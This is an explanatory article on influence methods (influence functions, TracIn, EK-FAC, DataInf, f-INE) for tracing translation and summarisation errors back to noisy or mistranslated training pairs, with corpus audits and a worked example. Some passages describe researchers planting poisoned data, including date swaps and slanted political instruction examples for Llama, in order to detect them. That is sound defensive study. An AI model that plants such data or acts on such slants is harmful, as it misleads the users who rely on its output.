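# Tracing model errors to noisy or mistranslated training data with influence methods, and cleaning the data

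## Bad training examples and the model errors they cause

Machine-learning models can reproduce the errors in their training examples. A translation model that has seen enough faulty translations will repeat their faults, and a summarising model whose training summaries name people absent from the article will add such people to its own summaries. Error tracing is the attempt to find the training examples that caused a mistake in a model's output, so that people can delete or correct them. The main tools are influence methods, which give each training example a score that estimates how far it pushed the model towards a given output. Error tracing is part of data cleaning, which *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), a review of 101 papers, defines as the detection or repair of corrupted, duplicate, incomplete, inaccurate or noisy records.

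In *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022) deliberately changed "August" to "January" on the English side of 925 sentence pairs in a German–English training set of about three million. For example, they paired "Dieses Gesetz wurde im August unterzeichnet" (this law was signed in August) with "It was signed in January". A translation model trained on this data reproduced the error in new sentences. When given a German sentence about a film that opens on 25 August, it gave the date as 25 January.

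A training example is one input with its target output; in translation it is a source sentence with its translation, or sentence pair. The model itself is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it assigns a probability to each possible output for an input. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, so a target with probability one has a loss of zero and an improbable target has a large loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training runs through the examples many times and moves every parameter a little against the gradient:

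θ ← θ − η ∇L(x, y; θ)

Here θ denotes the parameters, (x, y) the example, L the loss and η the step size. The procedure doesn't distinguish correct targets from incorrect ones, so each August–January pair shifts the parameters slightly and makes "January" a more likely translation of "August".

Retraining a model on a changed training set directly tests whether an example caused an error, but it is slow. The model of Lam and colleagues took six hours to train on one cloud machine. At that rate, leaving out each of three million pairs in turn would take about two thousand years. Influence scores estimate the result in less time.

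### Kinds of noise

A noisy example is one whose target is wrong for its input. Most parallel text (text in two languages, matched sentence by sentence) comes from the web, where software pairs sentences that seem to correspond. Often they don't, and the pair is misaligned. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, found the English date "24 March 2018" paired with the Portuguese "14 Novembro 2018", and a sentence about Boris Johnson as UK prime minister paired with a Dutch one about Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The August swap was artificial, but many similar errors occur naturally. Some misaligned pairs have even less in common. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Does Matter*, found passages of the Bible paired with Buddhist scripture.

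In a mistranslation, the two sentences correspond but the translation is bad. The annotation guide in van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025), *Quality Beyond A Glance*, gives "Meeting take place Friday 28 May" as an example. An untranslated copy repeats the source sentence as its translation, as happens with menus and copyright notices on half-translated websites. Text in the wrong language is more common than one might expect. Kreutzer and colleagues report that much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4, a large web collection, is really Twi, a language of Ghana. Machine-translated text that passes for human work is harder to spot because it may be fluent and roughly right. A model trained on it picks up the tendencies of an older and usually weaker system.

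Outside translation, the most common complaint is that the target text contains statements the source does not support. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with a deliberately inserted error, in which the article reports England's win at the Women's World Cup but the summary says China reached the quarter-finals thanks to a goal from Lucy Bronze. In classification, the target is a label, which can be wrong. Côté and colleagues point out that even ImageNet, an image collection that researchers long treated as free of errors, contains wrong labels. Developers also train language models on instruction data, which pairs requests with example answers, often written by another model. A noisy example in such data might be a worked sum with plausible steps and a wrong total.

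### How common noise is

Kreutzer and colleagues audited 205 single-language or language-pair corpora from five public collections. Volunteers labelled about 100 random lines from each corpus. Averaged across languages, 24% of the lines from WikiMatrix were correct, compared with 29% from CCAligned and 76% from ParaCrawl. When the auditors weighted languages by size, the shares rose to 51%, 54% and 83%, because languages with more data tend to have cleaner data. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. The organisers had asked annotators to be forgiving, so these figures are more likely to overstate quality than understate it.

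Van Noord and colleagues repeated the exercise in January 2025 with professional annotators, 200 pairs for each corpus and language, and a more detailed labelling scheme. In the four languages that all their corpora share, the annotators accepted as reasonable 32% of pairs from CCAligned, 39% from CCMatrix, 51% from ParaCrawl and 70% from the second version of MaCoCu, a smaller and more carefully built collection. The scheme has a separate class for "replaced content", which covers pairs that look like translations except that a date, name, number or phrase differs. These are naturally occurring errors of the August–January type, and they made up 23% of the CCMatrix sample, 14.5% of ParaCrawl, 10.6% of CCAligned and 6.5% of MaCoCu. All these percentages are uncertain, because two annotators who labelled the same pairs chose the same class between 45% and 80% of the time, depending on the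 language.

Training data for small languages is still very poor. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) audited the text available for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. The NLLB collection has more than 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but 99 of the 100 sampled were unusable. In HPLT 3.0, a recent monolingual collection, 12% of the sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. OLDI Seed, a curated set of about 6,000 sentences, was 99% to 100% correct.

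However, a single error rate for a whole corpus can mislead. Ranathunga and colleagues sorted several corpora by an automatic score of how similar the two sentences in each pair are, then had translators judge 250 pairs from the top 25,000, 250 from the bottom 25,000 and 250 at random. In the English–Sinhala part of NLLB, 20% of the top pairs were wrong, compared with 56% of the random ones. In the English–Tamil part of CCMatrix, 51.5% of the top pairs were untranslated copies, compared with 2.9% of the random ones, probably because a copy is identical to its source and therefore gets a high similarity score.

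*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) indirectly estimates how much web text is machine translated. It collects 6.4 billion sentences that have a translation in web crawls from 2017 to 2020. Of these, 57.1% exist in three or more languages. An automatic quality estimate averaged 74.5 for sentences in exactly two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more, which is consistent with mass machine translation. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence with a translation appears in 8.6 languages. No one labelled individual sentences as machine translated, so the 57.1% is only the share suspected of being so. The crawls also predate today's language models.

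Data that people wrote for a task can also be noisy. Ladhak and colleagues cite earlier work that found some semantic error in up to 40% of E2E, a standard dataset of short descriptions written from structured facts about places such as restaurants. None of these audits gives an error rate for model-written instruction data. That rate will depend on which model wrote the answers and whether anyone checked them.

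### Which kinds do the most damage

The classic comparison is Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*. They added one type of noise at a time to a clean German–English corpus, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data, and trained a new system for each combination. They measured the damage in BLEU, which scores the overlap between a system's translations and human reference translations from 0 to 100. BLEU combines the proportions of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes output that is too short. The system trained only on clean data scored 27.2.

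| Noise added to the clean corpus | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sentences | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Scrambled word order, source side | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Scrambled word order, target side | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| French in place of the German source | 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| French in place of the English target | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| English copied onto the source side | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
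| German copied onto the target side | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Raw web crawl (ParaCrawl, 2016) | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

By far the largest losses in the table came from copies of the German source in place of the English target. A 5% dose lowered the score by 9.6 points, and at 20% the system left 60% of its test sentences entirely untranslated. An older statistical system, which builds translations from counts of phrases, lost only 2.9 points at the full dose. Misalignment was by far the most frequent fault but did modest harm. Khayrallah and Koehn classified 200 raw ParaCrawl pairs by hand and found 41% misaligned, but training on a corpus in which half the sentences were shuffled lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

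In the same hand count, exact copies made up 4% of the raw crawl, so adding the crawl at 100% brought in copies equal to about 4% of the clean data. The system lost 9.9 points, close to the loss from 5% of copies alone. Copies may therefore account for most of the crawl's effect, although 200 pairs is a small sample to base this on. The comparison between types is also confounded, because the copies came from the clean corpus and resembled the test sentences in subject, while the French came from a different source. Khayrallah and Koehn give this different source as the reason the system was surprisingly resistant to the French.

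Those systems used recurrent networks, which Transformers have since replaced. Copied sentences harm Transformers too. Lam and colleagues saw one fall from 29.99 to 17.64 BLEU after they added about 176,000 copied sentences to its training data. For ordinary mixed noise, later work found that the amount of data also matters a lot. In the experiments of van Noord and colleagues, CCMatrix gave the best model for every language pair it covers except English–Croatian, despite its lower quality, because it is so much larger. When they cut all the corpora to the size of MaCoCu, MaCoCu gave the best results in most comparisons, often by a small margin. Kreutzer and colleagues had found something similar across 21 languages, where the translation quality of one multilingual model correlated at 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, at 0.66 with the amount of data, and at 0.73 with the product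 of the two.

A corpus in which nearly a quarter of the sampled pairs contain a replaced date, name or phrase can still produce the model that scores best on the usual metrics. Errors like these in the model's output still matter to customers, for example when a contract gives the wrong month.

### The error-tracing problem

Ladhak and colleagues give the task a formal statement. Let D be the training set and A the learning algorithm, so that f = A(D) is the model. On some inputs x₁, …, xₘ the model makes errors ŷᵢ = f(xᵢ), and for each of them a correct output yᵢ is available. An error-tracing method must return a set U of training examples such that the retrained model

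f_U = A(D \ U)

gives f_U(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. In the August case the errors are the test translations with "January" in them, and the obvious candidate for U is the set of 925 altered pairs.

Under this definition, showing that a list of plausible suspects caused an error requires removing them and training again. The definition does not require the members of U to be noisy, so a set that includes thousands of harmless pairs along with the 925 might pass. Practical work therefore also checks whether the examples found are really wrong. Sometimes no suitable U exists, as when a model mistranslates a word because the training set hardly contains it, and deleting examples cannot help. Strict equality is also too strong a requirement for text, because a sentence has many good translations. Ladhak and colleagues use the correct output closest to the model's own as yᵢ, which a person obtains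 by editing only the error. This corrected output is usually not the reference, which is the human-written target in the dataset and may differ from the model's wording throughout.

General filtering scores every pair for quality and discards the worst to raise the average, without targeting any particular error. Such filters do well on gross faults. *There's no Data Like Better Data* (2023) reports that the filter Bicleaner detected every planted pair in the wrong language and every untranslated one. A pair with the wrong month is harder to detect because it is fluent, in the right languages, and correct in every word but one. Filtering can also discard a lot of good data. Kreutzer and colleagues ran a language-identification filter over corpora that were less than half correct. It raised the median share of correct text from 13.8% to 43.9%, but with a 77.5% loss in recall, the share of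 good sentences kept. Error tracing starts from a reported error and can leave unrelated data alone.

### Measuring a search

Suppose a pool of N training examples contains n noisy ones, and a method picks k examples, t of which are noisy. Precision is t/k, the share of the picks that are noisy. Recall is t/n, the share of the noisy examples that the method picks. The base rate is n/N, which is also the average precision of random picking.

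A method's precision at finding noisy examples means little without the base rate, the share of the pool that is noisy. If half of a pool of 10,000 examples is noisy and a method picks 1,000 with 50% precision, it finds 500 noisy examples, as many as random picking would be expected to find, and the 9,000 left after deletion are still half noisy. If only 1% of the pool is noisy and a method picks 100 examples with the same precision, it finds 50 of the 100 noisy examples, where random picking would find about one, and removes only 50 of the 9,900 good ones. Base rates in published experiments differ about as widely. The pools that Lam and colleagues searched for planted month and country swaps were between 12% and 50% noisy, because the researchers had narrowed the pools to sentences with the relevant words plus a random sample. Each of the errors that Ladhak and colleagues planted made up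 between 0.35% and 1.17% of the training data.

Influence methods rank the training examples, and somebody has to choose a cut-off above which examples count as noisy. A high cut-off usually gives good precision and poor recall, and lowering it tends to raise recall and reduce precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the ranking over all cut-offs. One common way to compute it, average precision, takes the precision at each noisy example in the ranking and averages these values. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of examples that are noisy.

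These measures require knowing which examples are noisy, which is why researchers plant errors. BLEU doesn't require this, and it measures how retraining affects translation as a whole, but it barely changes when a single error is fixed. "The United States abandoned that guarantee on 15 January 1971" has only the month wrong, so nine of its ten words match the correct translation. In the August experiment, Lam and colleagues used nine of the 3,004 test sentences as queries for that swap. A retrained model could get the month right in all nine and its BLEU score would hardly change, so a test of error tracing has to count the errors themselves.

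## How an influence score is computed and how far it can be trusted

In leave-one-out retraining, researchers delete one training example, retrain the model from the same starting parameters, and measure how the loss on a given output changes. Repeating this for millions of sentence pairs is far too slow. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the influence function from 1970s robust statistics to estimate the outcome of all those training runs from a single trained model.

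### From retraining to a formula

Let z be a training example and q the query, meaning the input and output whose loss needs explaining. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ). Instead of deleting z outright, give it a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z; θ) and arrives at slightly different parameters θ_ε. The gradient at a minimum is zero:

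∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z; θ_ε) = 0

For a small ε the new minimum lies close to the old one, where ∇R was zero. Over that short distance ∇R changes in proportion to the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which holds the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Therefore

H (θ_ε − θ̂) + ε ∇L(z; θ̂) ≈ 0

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, and the parameters move by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂). Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the predicted change in the query's loss:

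s(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

This is the influence score. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z supports the query's output, and a negative score means the opposite. Published formulas differ in sign, so sorting a list without checking the convention can put the wrong examples first. Koh and Liang, for example, use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of giving z more weight. The sign to look for also depends on the query. If the query pairs a German sentence about August with the model's own translation, which contains the error "January", the altered pairs from the August experiment should have large positive scores. If the query uses the correct translation instead, they should have large negative scores.

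The formula gives larger scores to examples with a high loss, because their gradients are large. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Where few other examples constrain a direction in parameter space, the curvature is low, so removing z moves the parameters a long way in that direction. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them actually made it harder.

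### A worked example

Suppose we fit a one-parameter model, y = θx, with loss ½(y − θx)², to the training points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and a corrupted one, (2,8). The clean points all lie on the line θ = 1, but the best fit to all four is θ = 30/18 = 1.667. For the query (4,4), the model predicts 6.67 instead of 4, which gives a loss of 3.56.

The query's gradient is −(4 − 6.67) × 4 = 10.67, and the corrupted point's is −(8 − 3.33) × 2 = −9.33. The Hessian is the average of x² over the four points, 4.5, so nH is 18. The predicted change in the query's loss from removing the corrupted point is 10.67 × (−9.33) / 18 = −5.53. Retraining without it gives θ = 1 and a query loss of zero, so the actual change is −3.56.

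| Point removed | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| (2,8) | −5.53 | −3.56 |
| (1,1) | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| (2,2) | +1.58 | +2.32 |
| (3,3) | +3.56 | +10.67 |

The formula ranks the examples correctly but gets the sizes of the loss changes wrong. The first prediction is impossible, since a loss of 3.56 cannot fall by 5.53. One cause is that the formula keeps the Hessian of the full training set. Removing (3,3) halves the sum of x² from 18 to 9, so the true shift in θ is 0.67, twice the predicted 0.33. The other cause is that the formula treats the query's loss as linear in θ when it is quadratic. Both errors shrink when one example is a millionth of the data instead of a quarter, but removing hundreds of similar examples at once brings them back.

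The estimates are good on larger problems that also have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They then removed, one at a time, the 500 images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, retraining the model each time. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes. The derivation requires a convex loss with one minimum, which logistic regression has but neural networks don't.

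### Estimating the inverse Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian H with p² entries. For 100 million parameters that is 10¹⁶ entries, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(q) directly. They do this slow step only once for each query q, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

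Their preferred procedure is LiSSA, an iterative algorithm. Starting from the query gradient v, it repeats

r ← v + (I − H̃) r

where I is the identity matrix and H̃ is the Hessian on one randomly drawn example or a small batch. Software can multiply H̃ by a vector for about the cost of computing a gradient, without ever forming the matrix. If the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds one, r settles around H⁻¹v. For the digits, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps and averaged ten repeats. In a neural network some curvatures are zero or negative, so users add a small constant λ, the damping term, to the diagonal of H. Stopping the iteration early has a similar effect to more damping. The drawbacks are the thousands of steps for each new query and the noise from random draws. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, blame that noise for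 much of LiSSA's inaccuracy. When they drew examples according to an image classifier's own predicted class probabilities, 900 samples did as well as 1,300 random ones.

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, use Arnoldi iteration to do most of the computation once, in advance. It finds the few directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most strongly, and they then compare gradients along those directions only. Within them the Hessian is diagonal, so inverting it means dividing each coordinate by one number. The method ignores all other directions, although the inverse Hessian gives the flattest ones the most weight. Schioppa and colleagues argue that estimates along flat directions are also the noisiest, with variance that grows as one over the square of the curvature. On a network small enough for the exact Hessian, Arnoldi with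 enough directions found mislabelled digits better than the exact calculation did. They report speeds three to four orders of magnitude above LiSSA and about ten times above TracIn, and they ran the method on Transformers of up to 300 million parameters, including one trained on 100 million ParaCrawl sentence pairs.

TracIn does without the Hessian. A single training step on z, with step size η, changes the query's loss by roughly −η ∇L(q)·∇L(z), so adding up these products over training approximates what z contributed. Since nobody can afford to do this at every step, TracIn uses a handful of saved checkpoints:

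TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q; θᵢ) · ∇L(z; θᵢ)

The sign follows the convention above. The method requires computing one gradient per training example per checkpoint, and developers of public models often do not release the checkpoints. It also ignores how other examples compensate for a missing one. This does not affect the ranking in the toy example, because with one parameter the Hessian is a single number that rescales all the scores equally, but with many parameters the Hessian can reorder them. A related approach is to take a few gradient steps on the query and measure which training losses change.

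EK-FAC approximates the curvature in a form that takes little compute to invert, even for a large language model. It starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of H that treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and therefore never has negative curvature. It then ignores curvature between different layers. Within a layer that has M inputs and P outputs, it replaces the MP × MP block with a product of two small matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. If M and P are both 4,096, the full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. Finally, EK-FAC keeps the directions that these factors imply but measures the curvature along each one again. It fits and decomposes the factors only once per model, but every training example searched still needs its own gradient,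 and for a pretraining corpus, computing these gradients soon takes most of the compute.

Random projection shortens the gradients instead. Multiplying a gradient of d numbers by a random matrix with r rows gives a list of r numbers, and dot products between such lists approximate those between the full gradients. TRAK works this way and also averages over several trained models. The compressed gradients take less memory to store and less time to search, but Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) point out in *Toward Efficient Influence Function* that computing a gradient takes on the order of d operations and a dense projection r times as many, and that the projection matrix can take more memory than the model. LoGra reduces the computation and memory needed for projection by using the same layer structure as EK-FAC. It compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, before their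 product forms the full gradient. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri reduce them further by keeping only a random subset of the gradient's entries.

DataInf is designed for low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), in which developers freeze a large model and train only a pair of thin matrices beside some of its layers. The Hessian is approximately an average of one simple matrix per training example, and each of those matrices, once damped, can be inverted with an explicit formula. DataInf averages these inverses to approximate the inverse of the Hessian. For the curvatures 1, 4, 4 and 9 in the toy example, this gives 0.40, while the inverse of the average is 0.22. The error is smaller when fewer parameters are trained per layer, as in LoRA.

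Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri compared these approaches on four classification tasks after flipping 20% of the training labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with LoRA at its smallest setting. A higher score means that an approach detected the flipped labels better.

| Method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 0.665 | 0.498 | 0.578 | 0.509 |
| Gradient products, no Hessian | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.814 |
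| DataInf | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.934 |
| Random projection | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.933 |
| Projection onto main components | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.932 |
| Random subset of entries | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| No compression | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.802 |

Using some form of curvature clearly helped here, but LiSSA, the most computationally demanding way to include it, came last on every task. The three compression methods scored too close together to rank, because scores on QNLI varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.14. Flipped labels in two-way classification are also a much simpler kind of noise than mistranslations.

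### Long gradients and the cosine

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors. The query's length doesn't matter for ranking, since it is the same for every training example, but a training example with a very long gradient can appear near the top of the list for query after query whether or not it has anything to do with them. Examples with a high loss tend to have long gradients. So do long sentences, if the loss is a sum over words. The usual remedy is to divide by both lengths:

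cos(z, q) = ∇L(z)·∇L(q) / (‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(q)‖)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and measures only how well the two gradients line up, so it discards how much harder some examples pushed the model than others. In the toy example, which has one parameter, every cosine is +1 or −1 and the ranking among the three clean points disappears. Discarding magnitude also hurts error tracing, because a noisy example often has a high loss due to its wrong target, and this increases the size of its dot product but not of its cosine. It is reasonable to compute both scores, since most of the computation goes into the gradients they share, and to be suspicious of any example that ranks high by dot product for unrelated queries.

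### Which layers to use

To save memory, many implementations compute gradients for only some of the network's layers, traditionally the last. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued for using the first layer instead. Nearly every training example uses the last layer's parameters, and the examples update them in opposing directions. These updates mostly cancel, so the parameters hardly move, but each update still contributes to an example's influence score. They measured this cancellation by dividing the total length of all the examples' gradient steps on a set of parameters by the distance the parameters actually moved.

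Cancellation was clearest in the bias parameters, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In a small news classifier with 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings, the 102 biases had a cancellation ratio of 16,789, against 2,555 for the other weights. The main test removed the training examples that most supported a prediction, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of the right class fell, averaged over removals of several sizes. Leaving the biases out of the TracIn score increased the fall from 0.036 to 0.065. The fall was 0.077 with scores from the first layer alone and 0.016 with scores from the last layer.

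TracIn-WE, the method Yeh and colleagues propose, uses only the word-embedding layer, which holds one vector per word. Its score therefore depends only on the words that a training example and a query share. Each word's gradient still reflects context, because it has passed back through the whole network. All examples contain markers for the start and end of a sentence, so the method can connect texts with no ordinary words in common. On three classification tasks, TracIn-WE did 4 to 10 times better in the deletion test than methods applied to the last layer. Yeh and colleagues add that their findings on the last layer may not hold for tasks that generate text, such as translation and summarisation.

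Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the claim on newer models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks and scored every training example against a validation set. They then removed the 30% with the worst scores, retrained, and measured accuracy, using ten random seeds for each setting. Cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining (between −0.3 and 0.3). They also proved that including parameters with high cancellation can sometimes widen the gap between a noisy example and a clean one. The best layers for scoring were usually early to middle attention layers. Mistral did best with DataInf on layers 8 to 15 of 32. RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, did best with its final group of attention layers.

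Despite their titles, the two papers agree that the output layer is a poor place to compute influence scores. Vitel and Chhabra found that the classification head was the worst place in most cases, and on Mistral the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15%. The papers disagree about the embeddings, but their tests differed. Yeh and colleagues tested whether removing a few examples changes one particular prediction, which is close to error tracing. Vitel and Chhabra tested whether removing nearly a third of the data improves overall accuracy, which is general filtering. Shared words may well matter more for error tracing than for filtering.

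The size of the layer effect also depends on how the scores are combined. Summing them lets a layer with large scores outweigh the rest. Vitel and Chhabra's voting scheme, which picks the worst training examples separately for each layer and each validation example, raised DataInf's win rate against other settings on Mistral's first eight layers from 0.69 to 0.84. On Llama, though, no layer or method with ordinary averaging beat removing random examples. In translation, the result likewise depends on which network component supplies the gradients.

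### How well the scores predict retraining

Koh and Liang had checked their scores on one small neural network of 2,600 parameters, which they trained for far longer than usual. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether predicted and actual effects also agree in ordinary networks. They removed each of the 40 highest-scoring training images in turn, retrained the image classifier, and computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the handwritten digit that each network got most wrong, the correlation was 0.87 in the smallest network, 0.51 in LeNet (44,000 parameters), and 0.22 in the 50-layer ResNet-50. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, it was below 0.15 for both test images tried.

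The correlation depended heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. For a tiny network that classifies irises, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The choice of query also mattered. In one small digit classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 between test images, and estimates were generally better for queries with a high loss than for queries with a middling one. This is mildly encouraging for error tracing, because the correct output for a failed input usually has a high loss, but the evidence for this pattern comes entirely from images.

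Some of the disagreement comes from how the scores are checked. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs (passes through the data) with nothing removed, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. We can't expect to see the effect of removing one picture in 1.2 million against changes of that size. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) raises the related objection that the training procedure researchers use to validate the scores is not valid for most applications of deep learning.

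Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the mismatch apart. They list five ways in which an influence score for a neural network departs from leave-one-out retraining:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters and may end in a different minimum, while the influence function describes small movements around the parameters already found.
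- The damping term holds the parameters close to where they are.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes anything.
- The formula replaces curves with straight lines.
- LiSSA and similar procedures only approximate the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in every neural network they tried, among them a two-layer Transformer language model, where stopping early mattered most. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the scores do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it is the θ that minimises

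(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − ε L(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term D is zero when the prediction on a training input stays the same and grows as the prediction changes. The middle term favors a worse fit to z, and the last term keeps the parameters near their old values. Together, the terms make the model unlearn z while changing as little else as possible. On handwritten digits, influence scores for a simple network had a Spearman correlation of 0.01 with retraining from the start, 0.35 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.99 with this function. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the function as a remedy for the original formulation's poor performance.

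This is only partly reassuring for data cleaning. Bae and colleagues show that the response function can identify mislabelled examples, so a score that approximates it well can help find suspect examples. But people who delete those examples normally retrain the model from scratch, and the correlations were close to zero when the scores were compared with retraining from scratch. Those correlations concern single deletions, whose effects are tiny. Deleting several hundred examples that all lead the model to make the same error should have an effect well above the noise, although Bae and colleagues also found that the linear approximation gets sharply worse as more examples are deleted.

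### Seeds, data order and duplicates

Two training runs on the same data give different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. K and Søgaard (2021, *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*) measured how much this randomness changes influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, scored every training image for each of 200 test images, and compared the scores between runs. The overlap in the table is the share of the top tenth of examples that two runs have in common; random rankings would share 10%.

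| Method | Correlation, new initial parameters | Overlap | Correlation, new data order | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

Leave-one-out retraining, the supposed gold standard, is as unstable as the influence function, and K and Søgaard conclude that it can't be used to judge other methods. The plain dot product and the cosine were among the most stable methods but were worse than TracIn at finding planted examples, so stability alone doesn't show that a method is good. They propose averaging the scores over several training runs. Averaged TracIn was the best detector across their two datasets.

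They also point out a weakness that averaging cannot remove. If two examples teach the same thing, deleting either one changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives both a score near zero, even though deleting both may change the model completely. The August swap is an extreme case because deleting one altered pair leaves 924 others in the training set, so no single pair matters much. Gradient products work better for such groups because they give near-duplicates similar scores, so the whole group rises in the ranking together.

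Some kinds of score are more stable than these figures suggest. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports that self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, varies much less between runs. Scores for whole categories of data are also steadier. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that, in language models of 160 and 410 million parameters, the broad pattern of which domains contribute at which stage of training persisted when the seed and data order changed, except in one run where training had gone badly wrong.

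Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, build the randomness into the definition of influence. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but somebody who retrains once will probably see only the first. Panda and colleagues therefore treat influence as a hypothesis test: given a measurement from a training run, how easily can one tell whether a set of examples S was in the training data? If the test wrongly reports S as absent with probability α and wrongly reports it as present with probability β, the influence is

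μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A test no better than a coin toss gives μ = 0, and one with 16% errors of each kind gives about 2.

Estimating the two error rates directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm instead takes its measurements within one run. After each epoch, it computes the gradient products between the query and a random batch of training examples, once with S added and once without. At the end, it compares the two collections of values. It also trains a second model and subtracts that model's signal to make successive measurements less dependent on each other. The method's limitations are that the model has trained on S in both conditions and that the measurements come from a single training run.

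In tests on digits with 20% wrong labels, f-INE found about as many of the wrong labels as TracIn did. Its advantage was larger on Llama-3.1-8B. Panda and colleagues added 50 instruction examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning set, then ranked all the data by influence on slanted answers. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples. The top fifth for LESS, a version of TracIn that uses cosine similarity and LoRA gradients, contained 44%, and a random ranking would average 20%. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three training runs, relative to their size, than those of LESS. These results used 100 checkpoints, many more than most people save.

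### Choosing a method

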